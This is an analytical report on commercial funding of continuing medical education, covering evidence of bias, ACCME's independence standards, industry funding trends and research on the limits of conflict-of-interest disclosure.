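Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital asked 677 attendees at psychiatry courses whether the content was commercially influenced, with "yes", "somewhat" and "no" as possible answers. Of the 532 who answered for the whole programme, 11.1% chose "yes" or "somewhat", even though attendees' fees had paid for the courses in full. Policy and Medicine's *Bias in Non Commercially Supported CME Programs Still Small* (2013) describes the study.

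| Study | Saw bias, no company support | Saw bias, company support |
|---|---|---|
| Ellison and colleagues, online courses | 0.48% | 0.84% |
| Kawczak and Carey, Cleveland Clinic | 2% | 1.5% with one sponsor, 1.7% with several |
| Massachusetts General Hospital, reworded question | 11.1% | none studied |

The courses differed, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the question's wording seems to matter more than the funding. Some of the 11.1% may have been right, because speakers at an unsponsored course can still have company ties. Others were clearly mistaken, because 19.8% of the attendees who named a source of commercial influence blamed the event's funding, none of which was commercial.

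Doctors are apparently much more suspicious of sponsored courses in general than of the one they have just taken, in which they seldom report bias. In a survey of 770 people who attended HIV courses, 88% said that commercial support introduces the potential for bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Health professionals appear concerned about bias in commercially funded continuing medical education* (2011).

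### Why ratings are a weak test

An attendee can notice a company logo or a repeated brand name much more easily than something the speaker has left out. For example, a lecture on preventing strokes might describe three new blood thinners accurately but omit an older, cheaper drug that would suit many patients. A doctor who knows the older drug might wonder why it's missing, but one who came to learn what the options are would probably rate the lecture as fair.

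In the fentanyl study, Infeld and colleagues also asked some readers whether they had received the industry-funded text. Mad in America reports 14 of their answers, of which seven were right, which is what we would expect from guessing. Reviewers may also struggle to recognise commercial bias. In *Evaluating Conflicts of Interest in Research Presented in CME Venues*, Davis, Galliher and colleagues had peer reviewers and monitors assess presentations at two primary care meetings and found that their judgements of bias were subjective and variable.

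Attendees may not know who paid for a course. Doctors on a panel described in *State of play of CME in Europe in 2015* trusted courses at national society meetings more than stand-alone events, although companies may fund both. They also could not tell examples of accredited teaching from examples of company-branded teaching.

Bernard Lo, who had chaired a national committee on conflicts of interest in medicine, argued in 2013 that attendees probably underestimate bias because they often know too little about the topic to judge, have little incentive to comment carefully and usually get only one vague question. Policy and Medicine's *Continuing Medical Education* replies that doctors spend about a decade learning to question evidence. That training helps them judge a claim on a slide, but it helps less when the speaker omits a trial. Steinman similarly told American Medical News (2010), about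 the UCSF results, that "Bias can be very subtle" and that participants might not have seen it.

### Influence over the whole catalogue

Each rating also covers only one course, while a sponsor can affect the whole range of courses. Influence over which topics teachers cover, rather than what they say about them, is called agenda-setting.

Suppose a medical society has ideas for six courses on preventing strokes. Two are about new blood thinners, and the others cover diet, exercise, blood pressure checks and stopping unnecessary drugs. The society can afford only two courses itself. Drug companies offer grants for the two on blood thinners, so the society spends its own money on diet and exercise. The share of courses about blood thinners has risen from a third of those proposed to half of those held. Even if every speaker were fair, the evaluation forms would not show this shift, because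 attendees rate only the courses that took place.

Infeld and colleagues searched extensively for a module on breakthrough pain without industry funding. They found only modules funded by opioid makers, so they used a guideline instead. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, listed accredited courses on pain management and addiction in its *medical education resource catalog* (2003). *A comparison of educational events for physicians and nurses in Australia* reports that Purdue sponsored more than 20,000 pain-related programmes while promoting its long-acting oxycodone.

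These cases show that companies can pay for much of the teaching on a subject, but not how much of it would have existed without their money. Chronic pain is common and doctors want help treating it, so sponsors may have funded some teaching that doctors already wanted.

### The reviews that ACCME paid for

ACCME has twice commissioned and funded a review of whether commercial support biases CME. In the first, Cervero and He (2008) found about 2,000 potentially relevant articles and kept ten. They found no evidence "to support or refute" the charge of bias, the trade magazine MM+M (2008) reported. The second, *Is There a Relationship between Commercial Support and Bias*, by Cervero and Gaines, updated the first. According to HealthWorks Collective, Cervero concluded that no study had specifically measured the effect of commercial support on bias in accredited CME.

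Carlat Psychiatry Blog's *Literature Review Shows that Commercial CME is Hopelessly Biased* (2008) objects that Cervero and He discounted Wazana's review of 29 studies, which had linked company contact to prescribing. They did so partly because none of the studies measured patients' health, but ACCME had asked about bias, and a course can be biased even if nobody has shown that it harmed a patient. The objection is sound, but it does not justify the post's title, because only two of the 29 studies focused exclusively on accredited CME, and a change in prescribing is not direct evidence of what a speaker said.

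ACCME had a conflict of interest in paying for the reviews, because a finding of widespread bias would have reflected badly on its own rules. In *Independence from industry cannot be compromised*, ACCME went further than Cervero and He by writing that data suggest its rules are protecting accredited courses from commercial bias. Attendees' ratings are consistent with that claim but can't establish it.

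### Has anyone shown bias under the later rules?

The defenders' best reply is that critics have rarely shown bias in accredited courses run under the later rules. ACCME tightened its rules in 2004 and revised them again in 2020. Bowman's courses predated all of ACCME's rules, and the gabapentin and hormone therapy documents predate 2004. The Canadian lectures were not CME. The best remaining evidence of bias is the fentanyl module and the 14 modules on sexual desire, all from before the 2020 Standards.

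This evidence also comes from a small circle of researchers. Adriane Fugh-Berman, who runs a Georgetown University project on drug marketing, co-wrote both of those studies and the one by Goodwin and colleagues. *CME stands for commercial medical education* (Fugh-Berman and Hogenmiller, 2015) discloses her paid work as an expert witness for plaintiffs in lawsuits over drug marketing. That work is also a conflict of interest, which makes replication by other groups more valuable.

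The evidence on recent courses is thin, though McMahon overstated the case in telling MM+M that the critics "provide no evidence for their claims". Either the rules have removed most of the bias or too few people have looked for it properly. The UCSF results fit both explanations, because attendees would give high ratings whether careful screening had removed the bias or they had failed to notice it.

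Defenders also cite reviews showing that CME improves doctors' performance and patients' health. These reviews are good evidence that teaching works, but they do not show that sponsored teaching is balanced. If courses change what doctors do, any slant in them matters more.

### What a decisive study would measure

A decisive study would compare the content of accredited courses on the same conditions, with and without company support. Experts who do not know who paid would score transcripts of the courses against a checklist written in advance. Based on Lo's proposals, the checklist could start with whether the course compares the main options, including generic drugs and lifestyle changes, and whether it summarises all the evidence or only selected trials. At least two experts should score each course separately, since even trained reviewers can disagree.

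The sample would have to be much larger than Bowman's two courses. Suppose 20% of unsponsored courses and 35% of sponsored ones omitted an important alternative. Researchers would need about 140 courses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Companies support far more than 140 activities each year.

Comparing existing courses would not solve the selection problem. A provider could address it by planning its courses and then drawing lots to decide which receive company money. Any later difference in content would probably come from the funding.

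That experiment would miss agenda-setting, because the provider would have chosen the topics before receiving the money. To measure agenda-setting, researchers would need a list of every course each provider proposed, including those that companies declined to fund. They could then check whether proposals that suited a sponsor's products were more likely to become courses than equally useful proposals that did not suit them.

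## What independence rules did medicine adopt, and where did the money go?

American medicine adopted its independence rules between 1992 and 2020, often after a scandal or an official inquiry. The rules bar companies from choosing topics and speakers, and they require course providers to deal with speakers' financial ties. They do not limit how much companies can give. Companies' share of continuing medical education income fell anyway, from about 60% in 2006 to 44% in 2015, and it was 44% again in 2025. Between 2015 and 2025, grants became a smaller part of company funding, and advertising and exhibits became a larger part.

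### How the rules developed

In December 1990 a Senate committee chaired by Edward Kennedy held hearings on how drug companies marketed to doctors. In 1991 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug promotion, circulated a draft policy that would have treated company-influenced courses as promotion. ACCME adopted its first Standards for Commercial Support in 1992.

The FDA settled its own position in a 1997 guidance document on industry-supported scientific and educational activities. It listed twelve factors for deciding whether a course was independent, such as who controlled the content, who chose the speakers, and whether the provider also did marketing work for the company. Independence matters because a company may not promote a drug for uses that the FDA has not approved, but a speaker at an independent course may discuss those uses freely. Companies therefore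 had a legal reason to stay out of the planning, but also a commercial reason to pay for courses where speakers were likely to recommend an unapproved use. Parke-Davis's grants for teaching about gabapentin show how valuable such courses could be.

The ACCME next revised its standards in 2004, the year Parke-Davis's parent company admitted illegally promoting gabapentin. In 2003, the inspector general of the federal health department had advised drug companies to take decisions about educational grants away from their sales and marketing staff. The new ACCME standards required providers to resolve speakers' conflicts of interest; previously, disclosing them had often been enough. *Accreditation Criteria*, a 2021 reprint of those standards, shows that everyone who controlled a course's content had to report financial ties of any amount from the previous 12 months.

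In 2007 Senate Finance Committee staff published an inquiry into drug companies' educational grants. They found that companies had begun to separate grants from sales, but that a grant could still serve as disguised advertising. They also criticised ACCME for checking providers after the fact instead of monitoring courses as they took place.

Around the same time, ACCME changed who could hold accreditation. MM+M (2008) reported that education companies owned by marketing firms had to separate from their parent companies or lose their accreditation. The change addressed a known problem, since Parke-Davis had used education firms that also helped plan its promotion. The affected companies complained that other providers had similar conflicts. Some universities owned businesses that developed drugs, and some medical societies published journals that carried drug advertisements.

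Two expert groups wanted to go further. *Pharma and CME* (Fletcher, 2008) reports that a conference Fletcher chaired for the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a charity that funds health education, recommended that accredited providers take no commercial support from drug or device companies. In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, called for a new CME funding system free of industry influence and asked for a proposal within two years. ACCME adopted neither recommendation and still allows commercial support.

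Congress chose transparency instead, and the 2010 health reform law required drug and device companies to report their payments to doctors. The government has published these reports in the Open Payments database since 2014. The regulations at first exempted speakers' fees at accredited courses. The government removed that exemption starting in 2016, but a company still doesn't have to report a grant to a course provider if the company lets the provider decide whom to pay. The database therefore includes a cardiologist's consulting fee from a drug company but usually omits a fee for an accredited talk funded by the same company's grant.

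ACCME issued the current Standards for Integrity and Independence in December 2020, after two years of consultation, and gave providers until January 2022 to comply. It doubled the period that financial disclosures must cover to 24 months, partly to match new recommendations for medical journals. It also made speakers report every tie to an ineligible company, so that the provider, not the speaker, decides which ones matter. But it stopped asking about the ties of spouses and partners after privacy experts raised concerns, so a cardiologist married to a drug company's sales director may now have nothing to report.

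The rules are still changing. In December 2025 ACCME proposed banning gift cards and similar rewards for doctors who buy a course, according to *ACCME Call for Comment on Policy Prohibiting Gift Cards or Personal Remuneration* (2025) in Almanac, a magazine for people who work in continuing education. These rewards benefit the doctor personally when an employer pays for the course. Political pressure has also returned. Almanac reports that the federal Make America Healthy Again Commission mentioned industry-funded CME when it criticised the drug industry's influence on medical knowledge.

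### One course under the current rules

To offer credit for its course on preventing strokes, the medical society in the earlier example must be eligible for accreditation. The test in ACCME's *Eligibility* rules covers whether an organisation sells health products, lobbies for a drug or device company, develops non-accredited teaching with one, or shares managers with a sister company that does any of these things. A start-up working on a new blood thinner could hold accreditation until it applied to the FDA to begin human trials.

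ACCME excludes organisations that sell health products from accreditation, but not everyone with a financial stake in what doctors learn. Insurers, for example, can be accredited even though they save money when doctors choose cheaper treatments.

In 2017 a group of drug industry employees proposed that a European accreditor accept courses that companies help to plan and deliver. They drew a comparison with clinical research, where companies already play a large part. Griebenow (2017), in *Industry*, rejected the comparison because drug trials follow internationally agreed methods, but there is no agreed method for turning evidence into teaching. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, because a departure from a trial protocol is easier to identify than a slanted lecture. Griebenow was on the advisory committee of a European body that accredits cardiology courses, so he was also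 defending the system he worked in.

#### Planning the content

ACCME's *Standard 2* bars the owners and employees of ineligible companies from taking part in planning or evaluating a course. Recommendations about patient care must rest on evidence and give a "fair and balanced view" of the options. Speakers may discuss unproven ideas if they identify them as unproven, but may not promote them.

The society also can't give a company the names or contact details of doctors who attend unless each doctor agrees. This rule, new in 2020, makes it harder for sales staff to follow up after a course. Bowman and Pearle suggested follow-up sales visits as one possible reason doctors prescribed more of a sponsor's drug.

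#### Finding the financial ties

The society must ask speakers, staff, committee members, editors and reviewers about their ties to companies over the previous 24 months. ACCME's *Standard 3* notes that providers sometimes fail by asking only the speakers. A tie is relevant if the course content relates to the company's products or lines of business. A research grant counts as a tie for the lead investigator even when the money goes to a university.

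The rule on shares depends on whether the company is privately held or publicly listed. A speaker who owns shares in a privately held maker of stroke devices counts as an owner, and the society must normally exclude them. A speaker with a million dollars of shares in a large listed drug company does not count as an owner, and can speak once the society has taken steps to mitigate the conflict. The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for how much the shares are worth.

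The 24-month limit works in a similar way. In Almanac's example, a doctor whose company ties ended 27 months ago has nothing to disclose to the audience. If the ties had ended within the past 24 months and were relevant, the provider would have to disclose them, but their having ended would count as the mitigation. By that reasoning, a cardiologist could finish a consulting contract one month and teach about the company's drug the next. The audience would learn about the contract, but nobody would have to review the slides because of it.

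#### Mitigating and disclosing them

The society must mitigate a relevant tie before the person who has it begins the role, and must keep a record of what it did. For planners, that means before they choose topics and speakers, because a later review of the slides could remove a biased claim but would not change the speaker or topic. ACCME does not accept listening for bias during the talk as mitigation. It allows the society to tell speakers to take steps themselves, and suggests that the society "might then monitor" whether those steps worked.

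Before the course starts, the society must tell the audience who has relevant ties, which companies are involved and what each tie is. It must also state that it has mitigated all of them. It doesn't have to disclose amounts, because ACCME reasons that a payment of any size creates an incentive to keep the relationship going. That may be true, but without amounts the audience can't tell a $500 consulting fee from a $50,000 one.

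Providers need not check for ties in courses on non-clinical subjects such as leadership, or in spontaneous discussions between colleagues. When doctors earn credit by reading a journal article, the provider checks whoever chose the article but leaves it to the journal to check the authors. Doctors took part in journal-based CME about a million times in 2025.

#### Signing the agreement and separating the marketing

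If a drug company supports the course, its written agreement with the society must also name any other organisation that will handle the money. ACCME's *Standard 4* also covers support in kind. If a company lends ultrasound machines for a practical session, the society must tell the audience what was lent and by which company.

ACCME's rules allow a single company to fund an entire course and to choose freely which proposals it supports. Some providers set stricter rules for themselves. Washington University School of Medicine prefers several funders for each course and accepts a single one only if no other company makes the product or the others have declined.

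The last step is to keep marketing separate from teaching. When the two share a room, they must be 30 minutes apart, but an exhibition hall next door can stay open all day. ACCME's *Standard 5* bars company logos from slides and handouts but allows advertising in the conference schedule. Online, doctors must be able to take the course without clicking through an advertisement. Companies may not distribute accredited courses to doctors, so sales staff can't hand them out on visits.

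### How often providers break the rules

ACCME checks compliance when a provider applies for accreditation or renews it. The standard term is four years, or six for providers that earn a commendation. Each provider receives a decision report that marks every requirement as met or not met (ACCME, 2024). A provider that fails some requirements may keep its accreditation but have to send a progress report showing that it has corrected the problem. More serious failures lead to probation or loss of accreditation.

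ACCME itself made 150 accreditation decisions in 2025. Three quarters of the providers received standard accreditation, and 29% of those, or about 33 providers, had to send a progress report. Only one or two providers (1%) went on probation or lost accreditation. ACCME says problems with speakers' industry relationships "remained the most common reasons" for both progress reports and probation, but does not give the numbers. More than 80% of providers that have to correct a problem return to full compliance.

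These results show that providers still have the most trouble following the rules about speakers' financial ties, more than 20 years after ACCME first required them to resolve those ties. The results don't measure how many courses were biased. A provider can fail because it forgot to ask a committee member about consulting fees, even if the course was excellent, and a provider with complete records can still run a course that leaves out a cheaper drug.

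### Where the money went

Fletcher wrote that commercial support supplied about $1.5 billion of CME income in 2006, or 60%. Comparing that with the 22% it supplied in 2025 would overstate the fall in companies' share, because the two figures almost certainly count different things. ACCME's data for 2006 put commercial support, excluding advertising and exhibits, at about $1.2 billion, roughly half of income. Fletcher's total makes sense if it includes advertising and exhibits, and the matching figure for 2025 is 44%.

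The earlier data also left out the mostly small, local providers accredited by state medical societies, but this makes little difference. Companies supplied 44% of income in 2015 whether or not those providers are counted.

Commercial support in the narrow sense peaked at about $1.2 billion in 2007. It fell to about $860 million in 2009 and $740 million in 2011, and was $694 million in 2015. It then rose to a second, lower peak in 2021. The table uses ACCME's figures for all accredited providers, in millions of dollars.

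| Year | Commercial support | Advertising and exhibits | Total CME income | Companies' combined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 694 | 390 | 2,464 | 44% |
| 2019 | 777 | 542 | 3,059 | 43% |
| 2020 | 723 | 220 | 2,244 | 42% |
| 2021 | 895 | 368 | 2,812 | 45% |
| 2023 | 858 | 668 | 3,537 | 43% |
| 2025 | 842 | 847 | 3,853 | 44% |

The combined share hardly changed between 2015 and 2025, but more of it came from advertising and exhibits. Income from these more than doubled, while commercial support grew by 21%, which was less than inflation. Adjusted for inflation, commercial support in 2025 was worth less than half what it had been in 2007.

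Education companies and medical societies now depend on industry almost equally, but through different kinds of payment. The table shows their income in 2025.

| Source of income | Education companies | Medical societies |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial support | 36% | 5% |
| Advertising and exhibits | 8% | 39% |
| Both together | 44% | 44% |

A medical society could truthfully report that grants make up only 5% of its CME income even if its annual meeting depended on booth fees. The rules requiring written agreements and disclosure to the audience apply to grants but not to booth fees, although exhibitors may not influence the content.

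Providers report these income figures themselves, and ACCME follows up on unusual ones but does not fully verify the rest. Some of the advertising and exhibit money may come from recruiters, publishers or software firms, so 44% may overstate the share from drug and device companies.

### Why did commercial support fall after 2007?

ACCME's rules on how providers should run courses probably did not cause the fall. Commercial support kept growing after the 1992 Standards, the 1997 FDA guidance and the 2004 revision, and in 2008 Fletcher described a decade of steady growth. None of these rules limited the amount of support, and they may have encouraged it by making it more respectable.

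The change in who could hold accreditation is a more likely cause of the drop in funding, because it affected the education companies that received much of the money. Pfizer also announced in 2008 that it would stop funding courses run by commercial education companies, and GlaxoSmithKline announced a similar policy the following year. Both decisions came soon after the Senate inquiry, while prosecutors were pursuing drug companies over illegal promotion. Outside pressure may therefore have reduced funding mainly by changing what drug companies were willing to pay for.

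The recession probably made the fall steeper, since it ran from December 2007 to June 2009, just as support was falling fastest. But if it had been the main cause, we would expect support to have recovered with the economy. In 2015, six years after the recession ended, support was still more than 40% below its peak, even before adjusting for inflation.

For comparison, total CME income fell by 27% in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, but commercial support fell by only 7% and reached a new high for the decade in 2021. Companies can evidently keep up their grants through a bad year when they want to. The comparison is rough because the pandemic closed conference halls but not online courses, which companies often support.

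Several very profitable drugs also lost their patents around 2011 and 2012, which gave their makers less reason to fund teaching about them. Around the same time, Congress was preparing to publish payments to doctors. Because all this happened within a few years, annual totals can't show how much each cause contributed. Company policy seems the best explanation for why support stayed low, and the recession for why it fell so quickly.

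It is also unclear whether companies moved money from grants to booths to avoid the stricter rules on grants. The growth in exhibit income fits that explanation, but much of it came as conferences reopened after the pandemic, and societies may have raised their prices. A researcher would need individual companies' budgets to see whether those that cut their grants also rented more booths.

### Did the rules reduce bias?

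Cervero and Gaines found no study that specifically measured the effect of commercial support on bias in accredited CME. Without such measurements from before and after a rule changed, we can't directly tell whether the change worked. The fall in grant income is not a substitute for those measurements. Companies' grants supplied a smaller share of income in 2025 than in 2020, but the share of physician interactions that took place in supported activities rose from 13% to 22%.

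Davis and colleagues studied talks given in 2005, soon after ACCME began requiring providers to resolve conflicts, but they had no earlier talks for comparison. Two trained monitors attended each of 19 research presentations, and only one of the two knew what conflict the presenter had. They disagreed on nine of the talks about whether the presenter had mentioned a product that only one company sold. Since trained observers disagreed so often on a fairly simple factual question, a before-and-after study would need a much more reliable measure of bias.

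Five of the 19 presenters were company employees, including one chief executive. Under the current Standards, a provider would have to exclude them unless their talks were unrelated to the company's products or limited to basic science or research methods. The rules have changed who may speak, but nobody has measured how this affects what audiences hear.

The company behaviour recorded in the gabapentin documents can also be compared with today's rules. The rules forbid companies from being involved in a course's curriculum or giving grants in return for a promise to discuss a drug. But they would not stop a company from giving an unrestricted grant to doctors who already favoured its product.

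## Which conflicts of interest persist after disclosure?

Most conflicts of interest persist after disclosure. It leaves the financial tie in place, and people in experiments have often failed to correct for conflicts they knew about. Disclosure has more effect on the people who must disclose, because some of them give up a financial tie rather than announce it. But a disclosure statement covers only certain payments to certain people, and it doesn't address a company's choice of which courses to fund or a provider's need for the next grant.

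### How disclosure is supposed to work

In theory, a slide disclosing a cardiologist's consulting contract protects the audience. Doctors who read it can discount the cardiologist's advice, for example by checking it against a guideline. Because the cardiologist expects this, they have a reason to speak more carefully or to end the contract before the talk. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah accept in *The Limits of Transparency* (2011) that disclosure would probably work if everyone were perfectly rational and well informed.

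Real listeners face a harder task because they would have to estimate how far a particular contract has shifted a particular speaker's advice, then adjust by that amount. Most people have no good way to do this. Some even take a speaker's tie to a company as a sign of expertise and trust the speaker more.

### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested how advisers and listeners respond to disclosure. They assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. Advisers examined a jar of coins closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value. They could earn up to $5 for an accurate guess.

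In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and estimators knew about this conflict in only one of the two. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the results for six jars, which held $18.16 on average.

| Average per round | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
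| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' average suggestion by $4. Estimators seem to have discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the increase, so their guesses also rose. Estimators earned less with disclosure and advisers earned more, although both differences fell just short of statistical significance.

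The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because high and low guesses cancelled out. Even the advisers without a conflict had undervalued the jars, so an estimator who sensibly cut an inflated suggestion could end up further from the true value. This makes the experiment an imperfect test of discounting.

A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided the problem by using the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, about which both sides had much better information. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $255,394. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly more when the conflict was disclosed, but they still earned less than estimators who did not know about it.

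One reason for the poor discounting is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just heard. Cain describes another experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some also read a warning that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

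Advisers who disclose a conflict may then exaggerate to offset the discounting they expect from listeners, or because they feel that misleading someone is more acceptable after a warning. Loewenstein and colleagues call the second reason moral licensing, and their follow-up studies support it more clearly than the first. Participants judged misleading advice less unethical when the adviser had already disclosed the conflict. The evidence for the first reason was mixed, because some advisers toned down their advice for fear that listeners would see through it.

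The students in the coin-jar experiment knew they were misleading someone, whereas most doctors who speak for companies believe what they say. Doctors also have professional standards and a reputation to protect, so they may exaggerate less. But their sincerity also makes bias harder for the audience to spot. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose.

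A second opinion can help. In one of the follow-up studies, people who received advice from two advisers gave less weight to the one with a conflict, but only if they got both opinions at the same time, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased. A course with a single lecture on blood thinners can't meet those conditions.

### Pressure to follow advice that people distrust

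Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and put them in pairs of one adviser and one chooser. The chooser picked one of two dice lotteries while the adviser watched. In a pilot test, 98% of people had preferred the prizes in lottery A, but some advisers would get a roll of their own only if the chooser picked lottery B.

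Most of these advisers recommended B. Of the choosers who received that advice, 53% followed it when the adviser hid the interest and 81% when the adviser disclosed it. Choosers trusted the advice less after disclosure but felt more pressure to help the adviser, apparently because they took the disclosure as a request for a favour.

Disclosure may put pressure on patients to follow advice they trust less. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2019) asked 112 people to imagine that a doctor had recommended a clinical trial. Those told that the doctor would receive a referral fee trusted him less, but worried more that refusing would suggest they thought he was biased. They were about as likely to accept the advice as people told nothing about the fee, perhaps because the two effects cancelled out.

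In a field experiment that the same researchers described in the Los Angeles Times, pressure had the larger effect. Passengers filling in a survey could choose a lottery as their reward. With no advice, 8% chose it. When a man recommended it, 20% did, and when he added that he would earn a bonus if they chose it, 42% did.

This pressure is probably weaker in CME. In the dice experiments it fell when choosers could decide in private or change their minds later, and a doctor who attends a lecture usually writes the prescription days afterwards, out of the speaker's sight. The dice results apply more directly to visits from sales representatives who have just brought lunch. The pressure also fell when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, so a CME provider could list speakers' ties in the course materials instead of having each speaker announce them.

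### How doctors respond to funding statements

Doctors know more about company influence than most students do, so they might be better at discounting for it. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) tested this with 269 American specialists in internal medicine. Each doctor read three summaries of invented drug trials, which varied in quality. Each summary either named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH, a US government agency), or did not mention funding. If the funder was a company, the lead author also had a financial tie to it.

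Science-Based Medicine's *News flash doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones* quotes the main results. Naming a company as the funder, rather than mentioning no funder, reduced the odds that doctors would rate a trial as highly rigorous (odds ratio 0.63), have confidence in its results (0.71) or be willing to prescribe the drug (0.68). If half of doctors would prescribe a drug when the summary mentioned no funder, an odds ratio of 0.68 means that about 40% would do so when it named a company. The gap between company and NIH funding was larger.

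These doctors discounted company trials whatever the quality of the design, but nobody can say whether they discounted any given trial by the right amount. Kesselheim and colleagues worried that too much scepticism could keep good treatments from patients. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* argues, however, that some extra doubt may be rational, because a reader can't see whether a company has withheld data or left unfavourable trials unpublished.

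Several other experiments found no clear effect:

- Schroter, Pakpoor and colleagues, in *Effect of Different Financial Competing Interest Statements on Readers' Perceptions*, sent 749 British doctors a teaching article on gout or indigestion with one of four conflict statements. The statement made no significant difference to the doctors' confidence in the article.
- *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* describes a trial in which Dutch psychiatrists found a study of an invented drug equally credible whether or not they knew that a company had funded it. Psychiatrists who met sales representatives or received company funding found the study more credible than others did.
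- In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial among general practitioners, the result was also not significant, but it was too imprecise to rule out an effect.

The trial by Schroter and colleagues most closely resembles continuing medical education because it used educational articles, but fewer than one in ten of the invited doctors volunteered.

*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest test, a trial run with the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine* from 2014 to 2018. The trial covered 838 reviewers and 1,480 real manuscripts. For each manuscript, only some reviewers received the authors' conflict statements, so John and colleagues could compare ratings of the same work.

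On a five-point scale, reviewers gave manuscripts an average score of 2.74 with disclosure statements and 2.70 without them. For manuscripts whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 with the statements and 2.85 without. The 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from a drop of 0.05 points to a rise of 0.26, so the statements almost certainly did not make reviewers much harsher. In a later survey, reviewers said conflicts were important and believed they could correct for them. But when asked how they would have scored the manuscript in the other group, they gave almost the same score.

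The result shows that disclosure had little effect on a group of expert reviewers whose job was to look for faults. It doesn't prove that they missed any bias, because they might have judged the methods correctly and seen no reason to change the score.

John and colleagues also suggest that studies with invented summaries often find more discounting because a doctor who reads several in a row, each with a different funder, will notice the funder, while a reviewer with one manuscript may barely think about it. Conference audiences probably notice even less. Torgerson, Wayant and colleagues (2022), in *Ten years later*, cite evidence that some speakers show their disclosures too briefly for anyone to take them in.

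### When disclosure changes what advisers do

The evidence for disclosure is better when advisers can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, asked people to advise a partner on how many dots in a large grid were filled. In their first experiment, every adviser had a financial reason to push the estimate up. As in the coin-jar study, disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers overstated the number by 92 dots on average when their partner knew about the conflict, and by 29 when the partner did not.

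In the second experiment, 101 advisers could choose between a conflicted payment and one that rewarded accuracy. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflicted payment, but 33% did when they knew that their partner would learn of the choice. With disclosure, the average advice went from 62 dots too high to within 8 dots of the truth, and the share of partners who estimated correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Most advisers who refused the conflicted payment gave an ethical reason, and refusing it cost them money.

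The improvement came from the advisers who refused the conflict of interest. Among those who accepted it, disclosure made no significant difference to the advice. For CME, this suggests that disclosure helps most before a speaker signs a consulting contract. A cardiologist who has consulted for a company for ten years will probably add a disclosure slide rather than end the relationship.

A Massachusetts law that required drug companies to disclose their payments to doctors from 2009 produced a similar pattern among real doctors. Chao and Larkin (2022) compared more than 2,700 doctors at the state's academic medical centres with nearly 2,600 in four other states, for two years before and two years after the law took effect. They estimated that the Massachusetts doctors wrote 135,000 fewer prescriptions for marketed brand-name drugs, a fall of about 4%. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure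 of Drug Company Gifts* reports that prescriptions for generics did not rise to match, so some of the lost prescriptions may have been unnecessary.

The law also restricted gifts and meals, so disclosure may not explain the whole fall. Doctors who received the most from companies showed no significant change, so disclosure seems to have discouraged doctors with small ties without reducing the largest conflicts. Chao and Larkin concluded that ending these conflicts completely might take an outright ban.

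### What a disclosure statement leaves in place

Readers of disclosure slides can, at best, correct for what the slides contain. Six sources of influence can remain even when the disclosure is accurate. The table compares them with three remedies stronger than disclosure: recusal, in which a person with a conflict steps aside; a ban on commercial support; and separate funding, in which companies pay but an independent body decides who gets the money.

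| Source of influence | Recusal | Ban on commercial support | Separate funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's choice of topic | No effect | Ends it | Ends it |
| Company's choice of provider | No effect | Ends it | Ends it |
| Provider's need for the next grant | No effect | Ends it | Mostly ends it |
| Speaker's hope of future work | Little effect | No effect | No effect |
| Income outside the disclosed category | Little effect | No effect | No effect |
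| Friendship and gratitude | Helps if known | Helps in part | Helps in part |

#### The topic and the provider

In 2020, Larkin, Pericin and colleagues interviewed 22 Irish family doctors, one of them a trainee, for *GPs' perceptions of their relationship with the pharmaceutical industry* (2021). One doctor gave the example of a company that sells a vitamin D supplement and brings in a specialist to talk about the importance of vitamin D. The specialist never has to mention the brand. Even if the company disclosed that it paid for the evening, an attendee would have no way to know which other topics went without a sponsor. Replacing the specialist would not help, because the new speaker would cover the same subject.

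Companies can also choose which providers to fund. Some of the Irish doctors said their study groups kept full control over content and speakers, but another said companies tried to set the agenda at less experienced groups. Even where rules stop a company from suggesting speakers, it can fund a provider whose views it likes, as Parke-Davis did with gabapentin. The provider's staff may all be free of company ties, so none of them has a reason to step aside.

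Separate funding would end both kinds of choice only if the company could not attach conditions to its payment. For example, a company that makes a blood thinner would still be choosing the topic if it could reserve its payment for courses on blood thinners.

#### The next grant

Suppose an education company gets most of its income from grants and is planning a course on preventing strokes. One proposed speaker thinks doctors overuse the sponsor's drug. The sponsor says nothing, but the planners know they will apply to it again next year, and they invite someone else. The audience sees the sponsor's name but doesn't learn that the planners passed over this speaker.

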